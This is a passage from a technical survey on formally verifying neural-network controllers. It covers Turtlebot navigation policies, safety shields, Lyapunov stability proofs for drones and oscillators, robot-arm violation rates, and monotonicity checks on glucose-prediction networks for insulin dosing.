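A small robot that steers by a few distance readings needs far fewer inputs than the parking agent, so an exact verifier can check its network over whole ranges of inputs. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained 780 navigation policies, the networks that choose the robot's next move. All looked equally good in training, with success rates of at least 96%. The researchers then used Marabou to show that 778 of them had at least one flaw.

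### The robot and its training

The robot is a Turtlebot 3, a research platform less than 20 cm long, wide and tall. Its lidar measures the distance to the nearest object in seven directions, 30° apart, up to one metre away. The robot knows the direction and distance of its target but has no map, so it can react only to what the lidar detects at that moment.

Each policy has nine inputs (the seven distances and the target's angle and distance) and two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. Its three outputs are scores for moving forward 5 cm, turning left 30° and turning right 30°, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. An earlier design had 64 neurons per layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues chose the smaller network because it performed about as well and was faster to verify.

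They trained the policies in a simulator. The reward at each step was three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001 to discourage long routes. Reaching the target earned an extra point and a collision cost one. They compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms:

- DDQN learns to predict the total future reward of each action.
- Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, making actions that led to high rewards more likely.
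- PPO also adjusts the policy directly, but a second network estimates how promising each situation is, and the algorithm limits how much the policy changes at each update.

Each algorithm produced 260 policies, five from different points in each of 52 training runs with different random seeds.

### Collisions

The first property concerns an obstacle straight ahead. It covers every input for which

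- the forward lidar reading is between 0.135 and 0.185 m;
- the other six readings are between 0.2 and 1 m;
- the target is in any direction, but not so close that the robot has almost reached it.

For all these inputs, "forward" must not have the highest score. The robot's body extends up to 13.5 cm from the lidar and a forward step covers 5 cm, so it has no room to move forward if the obstacle is closer than 18.5 cm. The other readings are large enough to leave it room to turn. Two more properties place the obstacle 30° from straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. A robot that violates any of the three properties hits the obstacle within two steps.

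Without a map, the robot might meet any arrangement of obstacles, so the researchers allowed every combination of readings within these ranges. A violation shows that a dangerous arrangement exists, but not how often the robot would meet one.

### Endless turning

The robot should also reach its target eventually, but that is hard to state without a map. Amir and colleagues checked a weaker property, that the robot doesn't keep turning on the spot forever. The policy always makes the same choice for the same input, so if a series of turns brings the robot back to its starting direction, it will repeat those turns endlessly. The researchers looked for three such series: a right turn followed by a left turn, twelve left turns, and twelve right turns. Each turn is 30°, so twelve in the same direction make a full circle.

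A query about twelve steps contains twelve copies of the network and requires each copy to output the same turn. It also needs equations that link each copy's inputs to the next copy's inputs. Without them, the verifier could return a solution in which an obstacle disappears between two steps.

The researchers made these equations simple by spacing the lidar readings at the robot's turning angle. Suppose the readings from left to right are

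1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0

and the robot turns right. The next readings are

0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, l₈,

where only l₈ is new. The obstacle that was 0.3 m straight ahead is now 0.3 m away on the beam just left of centre. The target's distance stays the same and its angle changes by 30°. The researchers call this a sliding window. Twelve copies of the network contain 384 ReLUs, but a full circle involves only twelve different lidar distances, and the equations rule out many combinations that the verifier would otherwise have to search.

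These queries can't detect every way of getting stuck. A robot could also drive around an obstacle forever, or repeat a longer sequence of left and right turns.

### What the verifier found

Checking six properties on each of 780 policies required 4,680 queries, each with a 12-hour time limit. The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm violated each property.

| Property broken | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO | Usual time per query |
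|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 | seconds |
| Obstacle ahead and to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 | seconds |
| Obstacle ahead and to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 | seconds |
| Endless right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 | minutes |
| Endless left turns | 56 | 5 | 26 | hours |
| Endless right turns | 56 | 120 | 30 | hours |

752 policies, including every DDQN policy, violated at least one collision property. The loop queries ruled out another 26. The two remaining policies were both trained with PPO.

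Of all the queries, 9.6% timed out. These were all twelve-step queries, about 29% of which timed out. For DDQN, more than half of the twelve-step queries timed out. Amir and colleagues report that 44.8% of those that finished found a loop, but the share for all of DDQN's twelve-step queries could be anywhere from 22% to 73%, depending on the unfinished ones.

More training sometimes made a policy worse. The researchers counted the cases in which an earlier version of a policy avoided endless left or right turns but a later version from the same run did not. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. An engineer who keeps only the last version may therefore discard a better one.

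### How much a pass is worth

The verifier counted a violation only if the wrong action outscored the others by a set margin. For the collision queries, the researchers measured the gap between the highest and second-highest scores in ordinary driving and chose a margin larger than 75% of those gaps. The margin for PPO was 4.821, so if "forward" scored 9 and the better of the two turns scored 5, the robot would drive into the obstacle but the verifier would not count it as a violation. For the loop queries, the researchers divided the margin by the number of steps.

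The three algorithms produce scores on different scales, and the margin was meant to make the comparison fair. But because three quarters of a policy's ordinary decisions fall below the margin, a pass guarantees much less than it seems to, and either of the two remaining policies might still drive into an obstacle it had room to avoid. Collision queries take only seconds, so the researchers could easily have checked both policies again without a margin, but they don't report doing so.

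### Picking one policy

To choose between the last two policies, Amir and colleagues measured how cautious each was. They used binary search to find the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the policy would still move forward in at least one situation. This distance was about 0.42 m for one policy and 0.88 m for the other.

The cautious policy can fail when the target is close to an obstacle. If the target is 0.5 m in front of a wall and the robot approaches head-on, it stops moving forward 0.38 m short of the target. The researchers therefore preferred the braver policy, which can also take shorter routes.

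Verification clearly changed the decision about which trained policy to use. The success rates gave no reason to prefer any of the 780 policies, and one chosen at random would almost certainly have had a known flaw. The researchers also ran rejected policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed their flaws, although they don't say how many runs they made. The work reached the third stage of use because the policies ran on hardware, but the robot was a laboratory platform, not in service. *Artifact for Paper* (2022) makes the models and code public, so others can repeat the checks.

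### Would a cheaper search have done?

Amir and colleagues also tried a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score of the wrong action. With the same margin, the attack found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found. The share was highest for Reinforce policies, at 88%, and lowest for DDQN policies, at 53%.

The attack's misses matter more for choosing a policy than these percentages suggest. The attack found no violation in 919 of the 2,340 collision queries, but Marabou found one in 705 of those 919. An engineer who treated "no violation found" as a pass would have been wrong in about three quarters of those cases.

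The attack was fairly weak, however, because it started only from the centre of the input region and took 40 small steps. An attack with many starting points would probably have found more, but it still could not have proved that any policy was safe.

### A safety filter that runs only where needed

If nearly every policy has a flaw, engineers may prefer to keep a good one and add a shield. Like the monitor in the highway study, a shield is a program that replaces unsafe actions. Some shields need much more computation than the policy itself, which is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly.

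Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this cost by running the shield only for inputs where the policy might fail:

1. They divide the policy's input range into smaller regions.
2. Marabou proves that the policy makes no unsafe decision in some of these regions.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining regions.
4. They write each group as a compact condition on the inputs.
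5. While the agent runs, the shield switches on only when the current input meets one of these conditions.

The policy is safe on its own in the proved regions, and the shield protects it everywhere else. A group may also include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

Corsi and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the extra computation of shielding and still guarantees safety for every input. The reduction depends on how often the shield has to run. For example, if a step with the shield takes nine times as long as one without it, and the agent needs the shield for a quarter of its steps, the average step takes three times as long as an unshielded one instead of nine.

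The verification takes computing time too. Engineers would have to repeat it whenever they retrained the policy, but they could do so before the robot ran. The guarantee depends on exact proofs for the regions without a shield. If engineers identified those regions by sampling instead, they could miss a small unsafe region and leave it unshielded.

A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. If a robot is moving too fast towards a wall, for example, every action may lead to a crash. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops shields that always have a safe action available, even when the robot chooses from a continuous range of speeds and turns, and demonstrates them on a navigation problem.

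### Recent alternatives to checking the policy exactly

Exact checks have not scaled to larger navigation policies. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that tools for checking a single decision are the most mature, and that bound propagation outperforms exact solvers as the number of queries grows. Checks over many steps scale badly and have no standard benchmarks. Several recent studies therefore use weaker checks or verify something other than the policy.

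*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to estimate the regions where a policy makes unsafe decisions. It adds a control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle or one of these regions. If the policy's chosen speed or turn breaks the rule, the method makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

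They tested three policies on a physical Turtlebot 3. The filter raised the average success rate from 72.7% to 100% and cut collisions from 24.9% to zero. However, the averages come from only ten trajectories. The tests also compared policies with and without the whole filter, so they don't show how much the estimated unsafe regions add to the simpler rule of keeping away from obstacles.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares policies with a sound but incomplete method. For each of many recorded states, the method computes a set that contains every action the policy could choose if the sensor readings were slightly wrong. The policy's safety rate is the share of states for which that whole set stays within given safety margins. The researchers kept the networks small to make the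 check feasible.

The training method developed by He and colleagues, which penalises the worst runs instead of the average, had the highest safety rate, 99.1%, and a success rate of 98.3%. A rival method, RCPO, had a lower average safety cost in test runs but a safety rate of only 97.4%. The researchers conclude that average cost can hide risks. The safety rate can also mislead. A policy trained without a safety constraint scored 98.4%, higher than RCPO, even though it collided in 15% of its runs and RCPO in only 4%. One likely reason is that most states on a route are far from any obstacle, so a few dangerous ones barely affect the rate. The researchers also ran their policy successfully on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot.

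Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, do use an exact verifier, but they apply it to the safety filter. The filter contains a neural network V that assigns a number to each state x of the vehicle, and the states with V(x) ≤ 0 form its safe region. A MILP solver has to prove two properties for every state in that region:

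- the state breaks no safety limit, such as the minimum distance from an obstacle;
- if a fixed backup controller takes the next action, the following state is also in the region.

At each step, the filter predicts the state that the driving policy's action would lead to. If that state is in the safe region, the vehicle carries out the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. Either way the vehicle stays in the region, so it stays safe by the same induction as in the cruise-control proof, except that here a trained network, rather than the braking distance, defines the region.

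Because this proof does not involve the driving policy, engineers can use a policy that is too large to verify, or retrain it without repeating the proof.

Verification also shaped how Clement and colleagues trained V. An earlier method used a gradient attack to search for states that violated the two properties. As in the Turtlebot study, the attack missed some violations, and each miss could trigger a slow MILP run that failed. Their method instead uses sampling and decision trees to map whole regions of violations, and trains on examples from those regions. This made certification faster and generally produced larger safe regions. The MILP solver still provides the final proof.

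They tested the filter in a physics simulator and on a RoboRacer, a small autonomous race car, on a real circuit that it had not driven before. The car broke no safety limits. However, the proof covers a neural network model of how the car moves under the backup controller, and it assumes that this model is exact throughout the safe region. A learned model of a real car is unlikely to be exact, so the evidence that the physical car is safe comes from the test drives as well as the proof.

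## Robot arms and stabilising controllers

The Turtlebot study counted a policy as flawed if it broke a property for any input in the region, whether it went wrong for a handful of sensor readings or for half of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) had proposed a finer measure, the violation rate, which is the share of the input region where the property fails. One of its test cases was a network that moves a robot arm.

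Properties of this kind apply to one decision at a time. Engineers also want to know that a machine that has to balance, such as a hovering drone, will always return to rest, which takes a different kind of proof.

### Which joint movements are irrational

The simulated arm was a Panda, a commercial model. The network's nine inputs are the angles of six joints and the three coordinates of a target. Each of its 12 outputs scores one possible movement, a small turn of one joint in one direction.

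The researchers wanted to rule out decisions that make no sense in the arm's current state. If a joint is already at its limit, the network should never choose to turn it further in that direction, regardless of the other joints' angles or the target's position. Each of the six joints has two limits, so there are 12 such properties. These properties don't cover other dangers, such as the arm hitting a person or itself.

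These properties compare scores, which is awkward for interval arithmetic. If the wrong movement scores between 0 and 1 and another movement scores 0.7, the ranges overlap and prove nothing. The researchers' tool, ProVe, deals with this by splitting the input region. Suppose there is one input x between 0 and 1, the wrong movement scores x, and the best alternative always scores 0.7:

- From 0 to 0.5, the wrong movement always loses, so this half is safe.
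- From 0.5 to 1, the ranges still overlap. Another split shows that the wrong movement always wins from 0.75 to 1.
- A third split shows that 0.5 to 0.625 is safe.

Now 62.5% of the range is safe, 25% is unsafe and 12.5% is undecided, so the violation rate is between 25% and 37.5%. The true value is 30%, and further splits would tighten the bounds around it.

ProVe handles many pieces at once on a graphics processor and stops splitting at a chosen step size. Each split also leaves a small gap between the two halves, so the answer is exact only at that step size. For the arm, the step was the angle of a single joint movement.

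### What the violation rate showed

For both the arm and a wheeled robot, Corsi and colleagues trained networks from several random starting points and tracked the violation rate during training. The rate was low at first, when the robots hardly moved. Later, networks with the same success rate had very different violation rates, and these tended to rise towards the end of training. The researchers think the networks were learning shorter and riskier paths.

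They also suggest storing a list of the unsafe regions and checking it before every movement. The arm needs about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by 2°, and searching the list took less time than that for their trained networks, which had low violation rates. At a violation rate of 12%, the search would take about 1.02 seconds, slowing the joint from 200° a second to about 2° a second. For joint limits, though, the list seems unnecessary, because a program could compare the chosen movement with the joint's current angle and block it if it goes the wrong way. The violation rate is more useful for choosing between networks.

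The best evidence that violation rates help in choosing between networks with the same reward comes from aircraft collision avoidance. Six networks earned the same reward in training, but their violation rates ranged from about 50% to 5%. Their estimated collision rates fell in the same order, from 14.21% to 0.72%. The aircraft networks are the only ones with reported verification times. ProVe checked 15 standard properties in 1,163 seconds, while an older tool, Neurify, took 25,527 seconds.

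The violation rate measures the size of the unsafe region, not how often the robot enters it. It is therefore not, in general, an upper bound on the probability of failure in use, although Corsi and colleagues describe it as one. If an arm spends 20% of its time in states that make up 1% of the region checked, a violation rate of 1% could mean that it makes the wrong choice 20% of the time.

### Counting and listing every unsafe input

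Marzari (2026), in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, develops this idea into two formal problems, counting the unsafe inputs and finding all the regions that contain them.

Both are at least as hard as ordinary verification, since a count above zero means that a counterexample exists. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but a program that counts them has to account for the whole region. In the 3-SAT construction from the first section, if the network's inputs can only be 0 or 1, each counterexample is one solution of the formula, so counting counterexamples means counting solutions. Theorists believe that this is much harder than finding one. For formulas with only two alternatives per clause, a computer can find a solution quickly, but no fast method is known for counting all the solutions.

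Marzari therefore also develops approximate methods with probabilistic guarantees. Sampling can give such a guarantee, as in the estimate for the parking agent's noisy scans. If 1,379 random inputs from a box are all safe, then with 99.9% confidence at least 99.5% of the box is safe. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so sampling scales well. But the calculation is valid only if the researchers choose the box before sampling.

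### Proving that a machine returns to rest

A stabilising controller returns a machine to a chosen resting state, such as level hovering for a drone. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which this works. To prove that a region S lies inside this set, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, the energy-like measure used in the power-grid stability proofs. V must decrease as the machine moves.

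For a controller that acts at fixed time steps, let g(x) be the state that follows x, and let x* be the resting state. The conditions are

V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S, and

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The machine must also never leave S. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at every step, so after 50 steps at most 0.5% of it is left.

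Researchers usually train V together with the controller. They can choose a form for V that automatically satisfies the first two conditions, so the verifier only has to check the third.

α,β-CROWN searches a box, but S is normally the set of states where V is below some level ρ, so its shape depends on V. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, which can be impossible. Suppose a machine drifts 20% further from rest at each step and its motor can add a push u of at most 0.3 in either direction, so its position x becomes 1.2x + u. Let V(x) = x² and let the box run from −2 to 2. From x = 1.8, even a full push toward rest leaves the machine at 1.86, so V rises whatever the controller does. From x = 1, a full push brings the machine to 0.9, and V falls from 1 to 0.81.

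Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, solved this with a query that the tutorial by Li and colleagues also uses. For every x in the box, at least one of these must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region being certified;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is still in the box.

In the example, let ρ = 1 and κ = 0.1, and let the controller push back with 0.6 times the distance from rest, up to its limit. States at a distance of 1 or more satisfy the first condition and all others satisfy the second, so the query is true. A machine that starts at a distance of less than 1 from rest therefore stays within that distance, and V shrinks towards zero. The cruise-control proof uses the same induction, with the braking distance in place of V.

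Using the new query, Yang and colleagues trained a controller and proved it stable for a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane. Under the old requirement, they kept finding counterexamples during training.

### A worked example: the Van der Pol oscillator

The tutorial includes code for a standard test problem, the Van der Pol oscillator. It has a position x₁ and a speed x₂, and a controller that can push with a force u of at most 1 either way:

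dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + (1 − x₁²)x₂ + u.

Without control, the middle term speeds the oscillator up near the centre and slows it down further out, so it swings forever. The controller has to bring it to rest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.

Time is continuous here, so instead of comparing V before and after a step, the verifier has to show that its rate of change is negative:

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x₁)(dx₁/dt) + (∂V/∂x₂)(dx₂/dt) < 0.

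An obvious first guess, V = x₁² + x₂², can't certify any circle with a radius above 1, or an area above about 3.1, because at x₁ = 0, V rises whenever the speed is above 1. For example, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, dV/dt = 8 + 4u, which is at least 4 even with the strongest push.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained a neural network as V instead, with outputs between 0 and 1. For every state in the box, the verifier had to prove that

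dV/dt < 0, or V(x) > c₂, or V(x) < c₁.

In one run, c₂ = 0.99 set the outer edge of the certified region and c₁ = 0.0106 excluded a small core around the resting state. The core has to be excluded because the trained V isn't exactly zero at rest and its rate of change becomes tiny nearby. A second query checked that the oscillator can't leave the region through the side of the box.

If the verifier found a counterexample near either edge, it adjusted c₁ or c₂ to exclude that point. It could then continue without restarting, because the parts it had already proved remained valid.

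The certified region had an average area of 57.6, about 18 times the limit for the simple guess. The proof took 3.94 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took 39,265 seconds, or almost 11 hours. From anywhere in the region, the oscillator reaches the core in finite time and stays there. The proof doesn't show that it comes to a stop, but the core covers only 0.025% of the region.

### Larger machines

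The 2025 study by Li and colleagues also shows how quickly these proofs become harder as the state grows.

| System | Numbers in the state | Strongest result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Proved to reach the core | 3.94 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Proved to reach the core | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Proved never to leave a smaller region | 58 hours |
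| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Came to rest in over a million simulated flights | no proof |

For the drone with a six-number state, the researchers also report a region of attraction over 100,000 times larger than earlier methods had found, but they only searched it for counterexamples and did not prove the result.

Proofs for controllers with fixed time steps are faster. The proofs by Yang and colleagues took 1.1 hours for the drone in a vertical plane and 8.9 hours for a version that receives only lidar distances and uses a second network to estimate its state. The controllers had only two layers of eight neurons.

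Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, cut these times by including the verifier's bounds in training, as Giraud and colleagues did for power grids. They divided the box into smaller ones, penalised the network wherever the bounds failed to prove the condition, and split the difficult boxes again. The final verification started from these boxes and took 49 seconds for the first drone and 0.8 hours for the lidar version.

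Training took longer, so the total time for the first drone rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. For the lidar drone, it fell from about 9 hours to 2.8. The lidar drone's certified region was also 164 times larger by volume. Because the region has eight dimensions, that makes it a little less than twice as wide in each direction on average (164 is about 1.9⁸). It still fills only about 0.1% of the box.

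### How much depends on the model

All these stability proofs assume that the equations of motion are known and correct. The faster proofs also replace continuous motion with steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds and don't cover the motion between steps.

Engineers can allow for some error by adding a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, to the query. The tutorial's version lets the disturbance raise V by a limited amount at each step. If V falls by at least 10% per step and the region ends at V = 1, the disturbance can add as much as 0.1 without pushing the machine out of the region, because 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. However, the machine may never come to rest. The disturbance also gives the verifier more inputs to split, and engineers have to know how large it can be.

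The arm's joint-limit properties depend much less on physics, since they concern only the network's output in a given state. But proving them doesn't show where the arm will go. Corsi and colleagues report no trial on a physical arm, and the three stability studies report only simulations, so all of these networks are at the first stage of use.

A proof can also fail because someone wrote the query incorrectly. Yang and colleagues found such an error in the published code of an earlier method, in a test with a simulated vertical-takeoff aircraft. The code should have left out only states whose six numbers were all close to zero. Instead it left out every state with at least one number close to zero, about 47% of the box. After its developers corrected the code, the method could no longer train a controller for that aircraft.

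## Predicting blood glucose for automated insulin delivery

The human body is harder to describe with equations than a drone's motion, so researchers have trained neural networks on patients' records to predict how blood glucose will respond to insulin. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) used a MILP solver to check whether three such networks had learned the basic fact that insulin lowers blood glucose, and found that two had not.

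### The artificial pancreas

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages organs over time, while too much can lower it enough to cause coma or death. The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. The pump delivers background insulin in small, steady doses of less than 0.1 units, and larger doses called boluses before meals or to correct a high reading. Insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and stays in the body for seven hours or more, so the algorithm has to predict glucose well ahead. It also can't undo an overdose, because commercial pumps at the time of the study could not deliver glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose.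 The patient had to drink juice or eat something sugary instead.

In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan had already built a controller in which a neural network predicts glucose and an optimiser uses the predictions to choose insulin doses. The optimiser picks the dose with the best predicted result, so a prediction error can lead to a wrong dose. If the network predicts that insulin raises glucose, the controller might respond to a dangerously low reading with more insulin.

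Kushner and colleagues therefore checked that, with all other inputs equal, more insulin never raises the predicted glucose. This property, called monotonicity, involves the network's outputs for two different inputs, whereas most properties in earlier sections concern one input at a time.

### Why the data teach the opposite

People usually take a large bolus just before they eat. Suppose someone takes 5 units with lunch and their glucose rises from 120 to 180 mg/dL over the next hour. The food caused the rise, and the insulin kept it from being larger. But people don't record their meals reliably, so these networks receive only glucose and insulin readings, which show a large dose followed by a rise.

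Kushner and colleagues tried to limit this problem by removing sequences with a meal between the last input and the predicted value. Two of the networks still learned the wrong relationship, perhaps because people had left some meals unrecorded or had eaten shortly before the last input.

Automated controllers add another misleading pattern to the data, since they give more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured this in simulated patients using Control-IQ, a commercial controller. Higher background insulin was followed by higher glucose (correlation 0.45). When the researchers changed the insulin themselves and kept everything else the same, the correlation was −0.93. As more patients use automated pumps, more of the training data will contain this pattern.

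*Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (2024) warns that a model may also make the opposite error and predict that eating lowers glucose, because insulin so often accompanies a meal.

### Checking two copies of the network

Each network takes seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, covering the last 30 minutes in five-minute steps, and predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead. To test one of the insulin inputs, the researchers place two identical copies of the network, F, side by side. Both copies receive the same 14 inputs, except that the second copy's dose at the tested time is higher by ε, which can be anything from 0 to 0.1 units. The solver then maximises

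z = F(inputs with the higher dose) − F(original inputs).

If the maximum is zero or less, extra insulin at that time never raises the forecast. If it is positive, the solver returns a glucose history and two doses where the larger dose gives a higher forecast.

The copies have to share their inputs within a single query. Otherwise the solver could compare a patient with high glucose to one with low glucose.

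Testing increases of up to 0.1 units is enough to cover larger ones. An increase from 0 to 5 units can be split into fifty steps of 0.1 units, and if none of those steps raises the forecast, the whole increase doesn't either.

The researchers limited the search to plausible inputs. Glucose had to stay between 40 and 400 mg/dL and change by at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The tested dose could be up to 5 units. The other six doses had to be background doses of at most 0.1 units, since two large boluses within half an hour would be unusual.

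### Equal accuracy, opposite behaviour

The training data came from a clinical trial and contained an average of about 38 days of sensor and pump records per person. The paper gives the number of participants as 24 in one place and 29 in another. Kushner and colleagues trained three networks:

- M1 is a standard network with two hidden layers of 8 neurons.
- M2 processes glucose and insulin in separate parts of the first layer and combines them in the second.
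- M3 has the same layout as M2, but its weights are restricted so that insulin can only lower the forecast.

The table compares them with a baseline that predicts no change in glucose. It lists the root-mean-square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

| Model | Error (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the true value | More insulin never raises the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
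| M1 | 46 | 63% | Violated |
| M2 | 47 | 62% | Violated |
| M3 | 46 | 61% | Proved |
| No change | 56 | 58% | – |

An engineer could not detect the problem with M1 or M2 from their accuracy figures. The largest violation was in M2, where an extra 0.1 units of insulin given 15 minutes before the forecast raised the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL.

In one counterexample for M2, the glucose readings were 176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77 mg/dL, and raising one insulin dose from 0.09 to 0.2 units raised the forecast from 287 to 313 mg/dL. Kushner and colleagues acknowledge that real patients seldom show such a pattern of readings. Almost every change between readings is 25 mg/dL, the largest they allowed, so the counterexample lies at the edge of the permitted region, as it did for the power grid dispatch networks.

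### The repeat on recorded glucose

To find out whether the violations depended on unrealistic glucose histories, the researchers took 10,800 seven-reading sequences from the trial data. They ran the solver again for each one, with the glucose readings fixed and only the insulin free to vary. The worst violations were nearly the same as before. Here is one for M2:

| Minutes before the forecast | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
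|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 |
| Insulin, first copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insulin, second copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first copy predicts 181.4 mg/dL in an hour and the second predicts 207.7. Both forecasts look doubtful for someone whose glucose has just fallen to 43, and the extra insulin makes the forecast worse. A controller can't take back a dose from 15 minutes ago, but it might respond to a forecast of 208 by giving more insulin to a person who urgently needs sugar.

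The last reading is 29 mg/dL below the one before, a steeper drop than the first search allowed. Real data can therefore fall outside limits that look generous, although this drop could be a sensor error.

The repeat makes the violations much harder to dismiss, but Kushner and colleagues report the worst result over all 10,800 sequences, not how many had a violation. The solver still chose the insulin doses, so only the glucose values in each counterexample came from a patient.

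They also ran the general search separately for low, normal and high glucose, and found much smaller violations when glucose was high. They attribute this to people with high readings often taking a correction bolus without eating, so the data in this range shows insulin lowering glucose. The high range also had the most data, with 48% of the readings, while the low range had only 6%. The networks were therefore least reliable at low glucose, where extra insulin is most dangerous.

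Training a network took an average of 10 minutes 42 seconds on a laptop, but the paper gives no verification times. The checks were probably quick, because two copies of M1 contain only 32 ReLUs and the repeat required at least 10,800 solver runs per network. According to Kushner's conference abstract on the study, the team combined the MILP solver with a local gradient search. Dutta, Kushner and colleagues describe such a tool in *Sherlock*. It starts from a random input and follows the gradient to a local maximum, then uses the solver to check whether any input gives an output higher by at least a set amount. It repeats the search from any such input until the solver finds none, which shows that the last maximum is within that amount of the true one. On a network with 100 neurons and two inputs, the tool took about a second.

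### What the verifier added for M3

M3 would have satisfied the property without a verifier. The weights along each path from an insulin input to the output are multiplied together, and a ReLU never reverses the direction of a change. If every product is zero or negative, more insulin can't raise the forecast. During training, the researchers set any weight that broke this rule to zero. An engineer can confirm the result by checking the signs of the weights, and the guarantee covers all inputs, not just the region the solver searched.

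For M3, the solver mainly confirmed that the code behaved as the theory predicts. It was more useful for M1 and M2, where it showed that the standard training method fails and that splitting the first layer does not fix it. These failures are a good reason to choose M3, which the accuracy figures alone did not provide.

A verifier can add more when a network is monotonic but its signs don't show it. Suppose the effect of x units of insulin on the forecast is

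−20·ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 1).

The first unit of insulin lowers the forecast by 20 mg/dL and each further unit lowers it by 10. More insulin never raises the forecast, but the sign test fails because the second term has a positive weight. A solver can still prove the property.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, built a training method on this idea. They penalise a network for slopes in the wrong direction at random inputs, then use a MILP solver to find the worst slope in the input region. If the solver can't prove that the slope is always acceptable, they increase the penalty tenfold and train again. In one verified network, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had the wrong sign. Verification took less than 4 seconds for 100 neurons in the first layer on a 48-core machine.

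On data about criminal reoffending, their network was 68.8% accurate, compared with 67.3% for a network of the same size with sign restrictions. They point out that ReLU networks with only non-negative weights are always convex, which limits the shapes they can learn. M3 has a similar limit. For a given glucose history, each extra 0.1 units of insulin can lower the forecast by no more than the previous 0.1 units did. Liu and colleagues did not test glucose networks, but M1 is small enough that their approach should work for it.

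Monotonicity checks are no easier than other exact checks in the worst case. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that they are co-NP-complete, so finding a violation is as hard as the 3-SAT problem in the first section. Another exact method, in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), checks the sign of the slope on every linear piece of the network, which also shows where in the input region monotonicity fails.

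The property is weak, because a network that ignores insulin satisfies it. M3 responded less to insulin than M1 and M2 did, and the proof doesn't show that M3 responds enough to be useful for choosing a dose. The same two-copy query could test a stronger property that the signs of the weights can't guarantee, such as that an extra 0.1 units of insulin always lowers the forecast by at least some minimum.

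### An assurance case for a glucose predictor

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The US Food and Drug Administration suggests that makers of infusion pumps submit one when they seek approval. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) presents one for an artificial pancreas and uses exact verification as part of the evidence.

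Their two main claims are that the dosing algorithm is safe if the glucose forecasts are accurate, and that the forecasts are accurate. They break the second claim down into requirements based on physiology, such as that meals raise glucose, insulin lowers it and glucose never changes impossibly fast.

They trained a network on 20 simulated patients. It takes an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data and predicts the next 30 minutes. Larger networks had similar errors, so they chose one with two hidden layers of only 8 neurons to make verification easier. Its error was 3.03 mg/dL, well within their limit of 12. They then used nnenum to check the physiological requirements, with limits based on the data and the literature. The network violated every requirement they could test.

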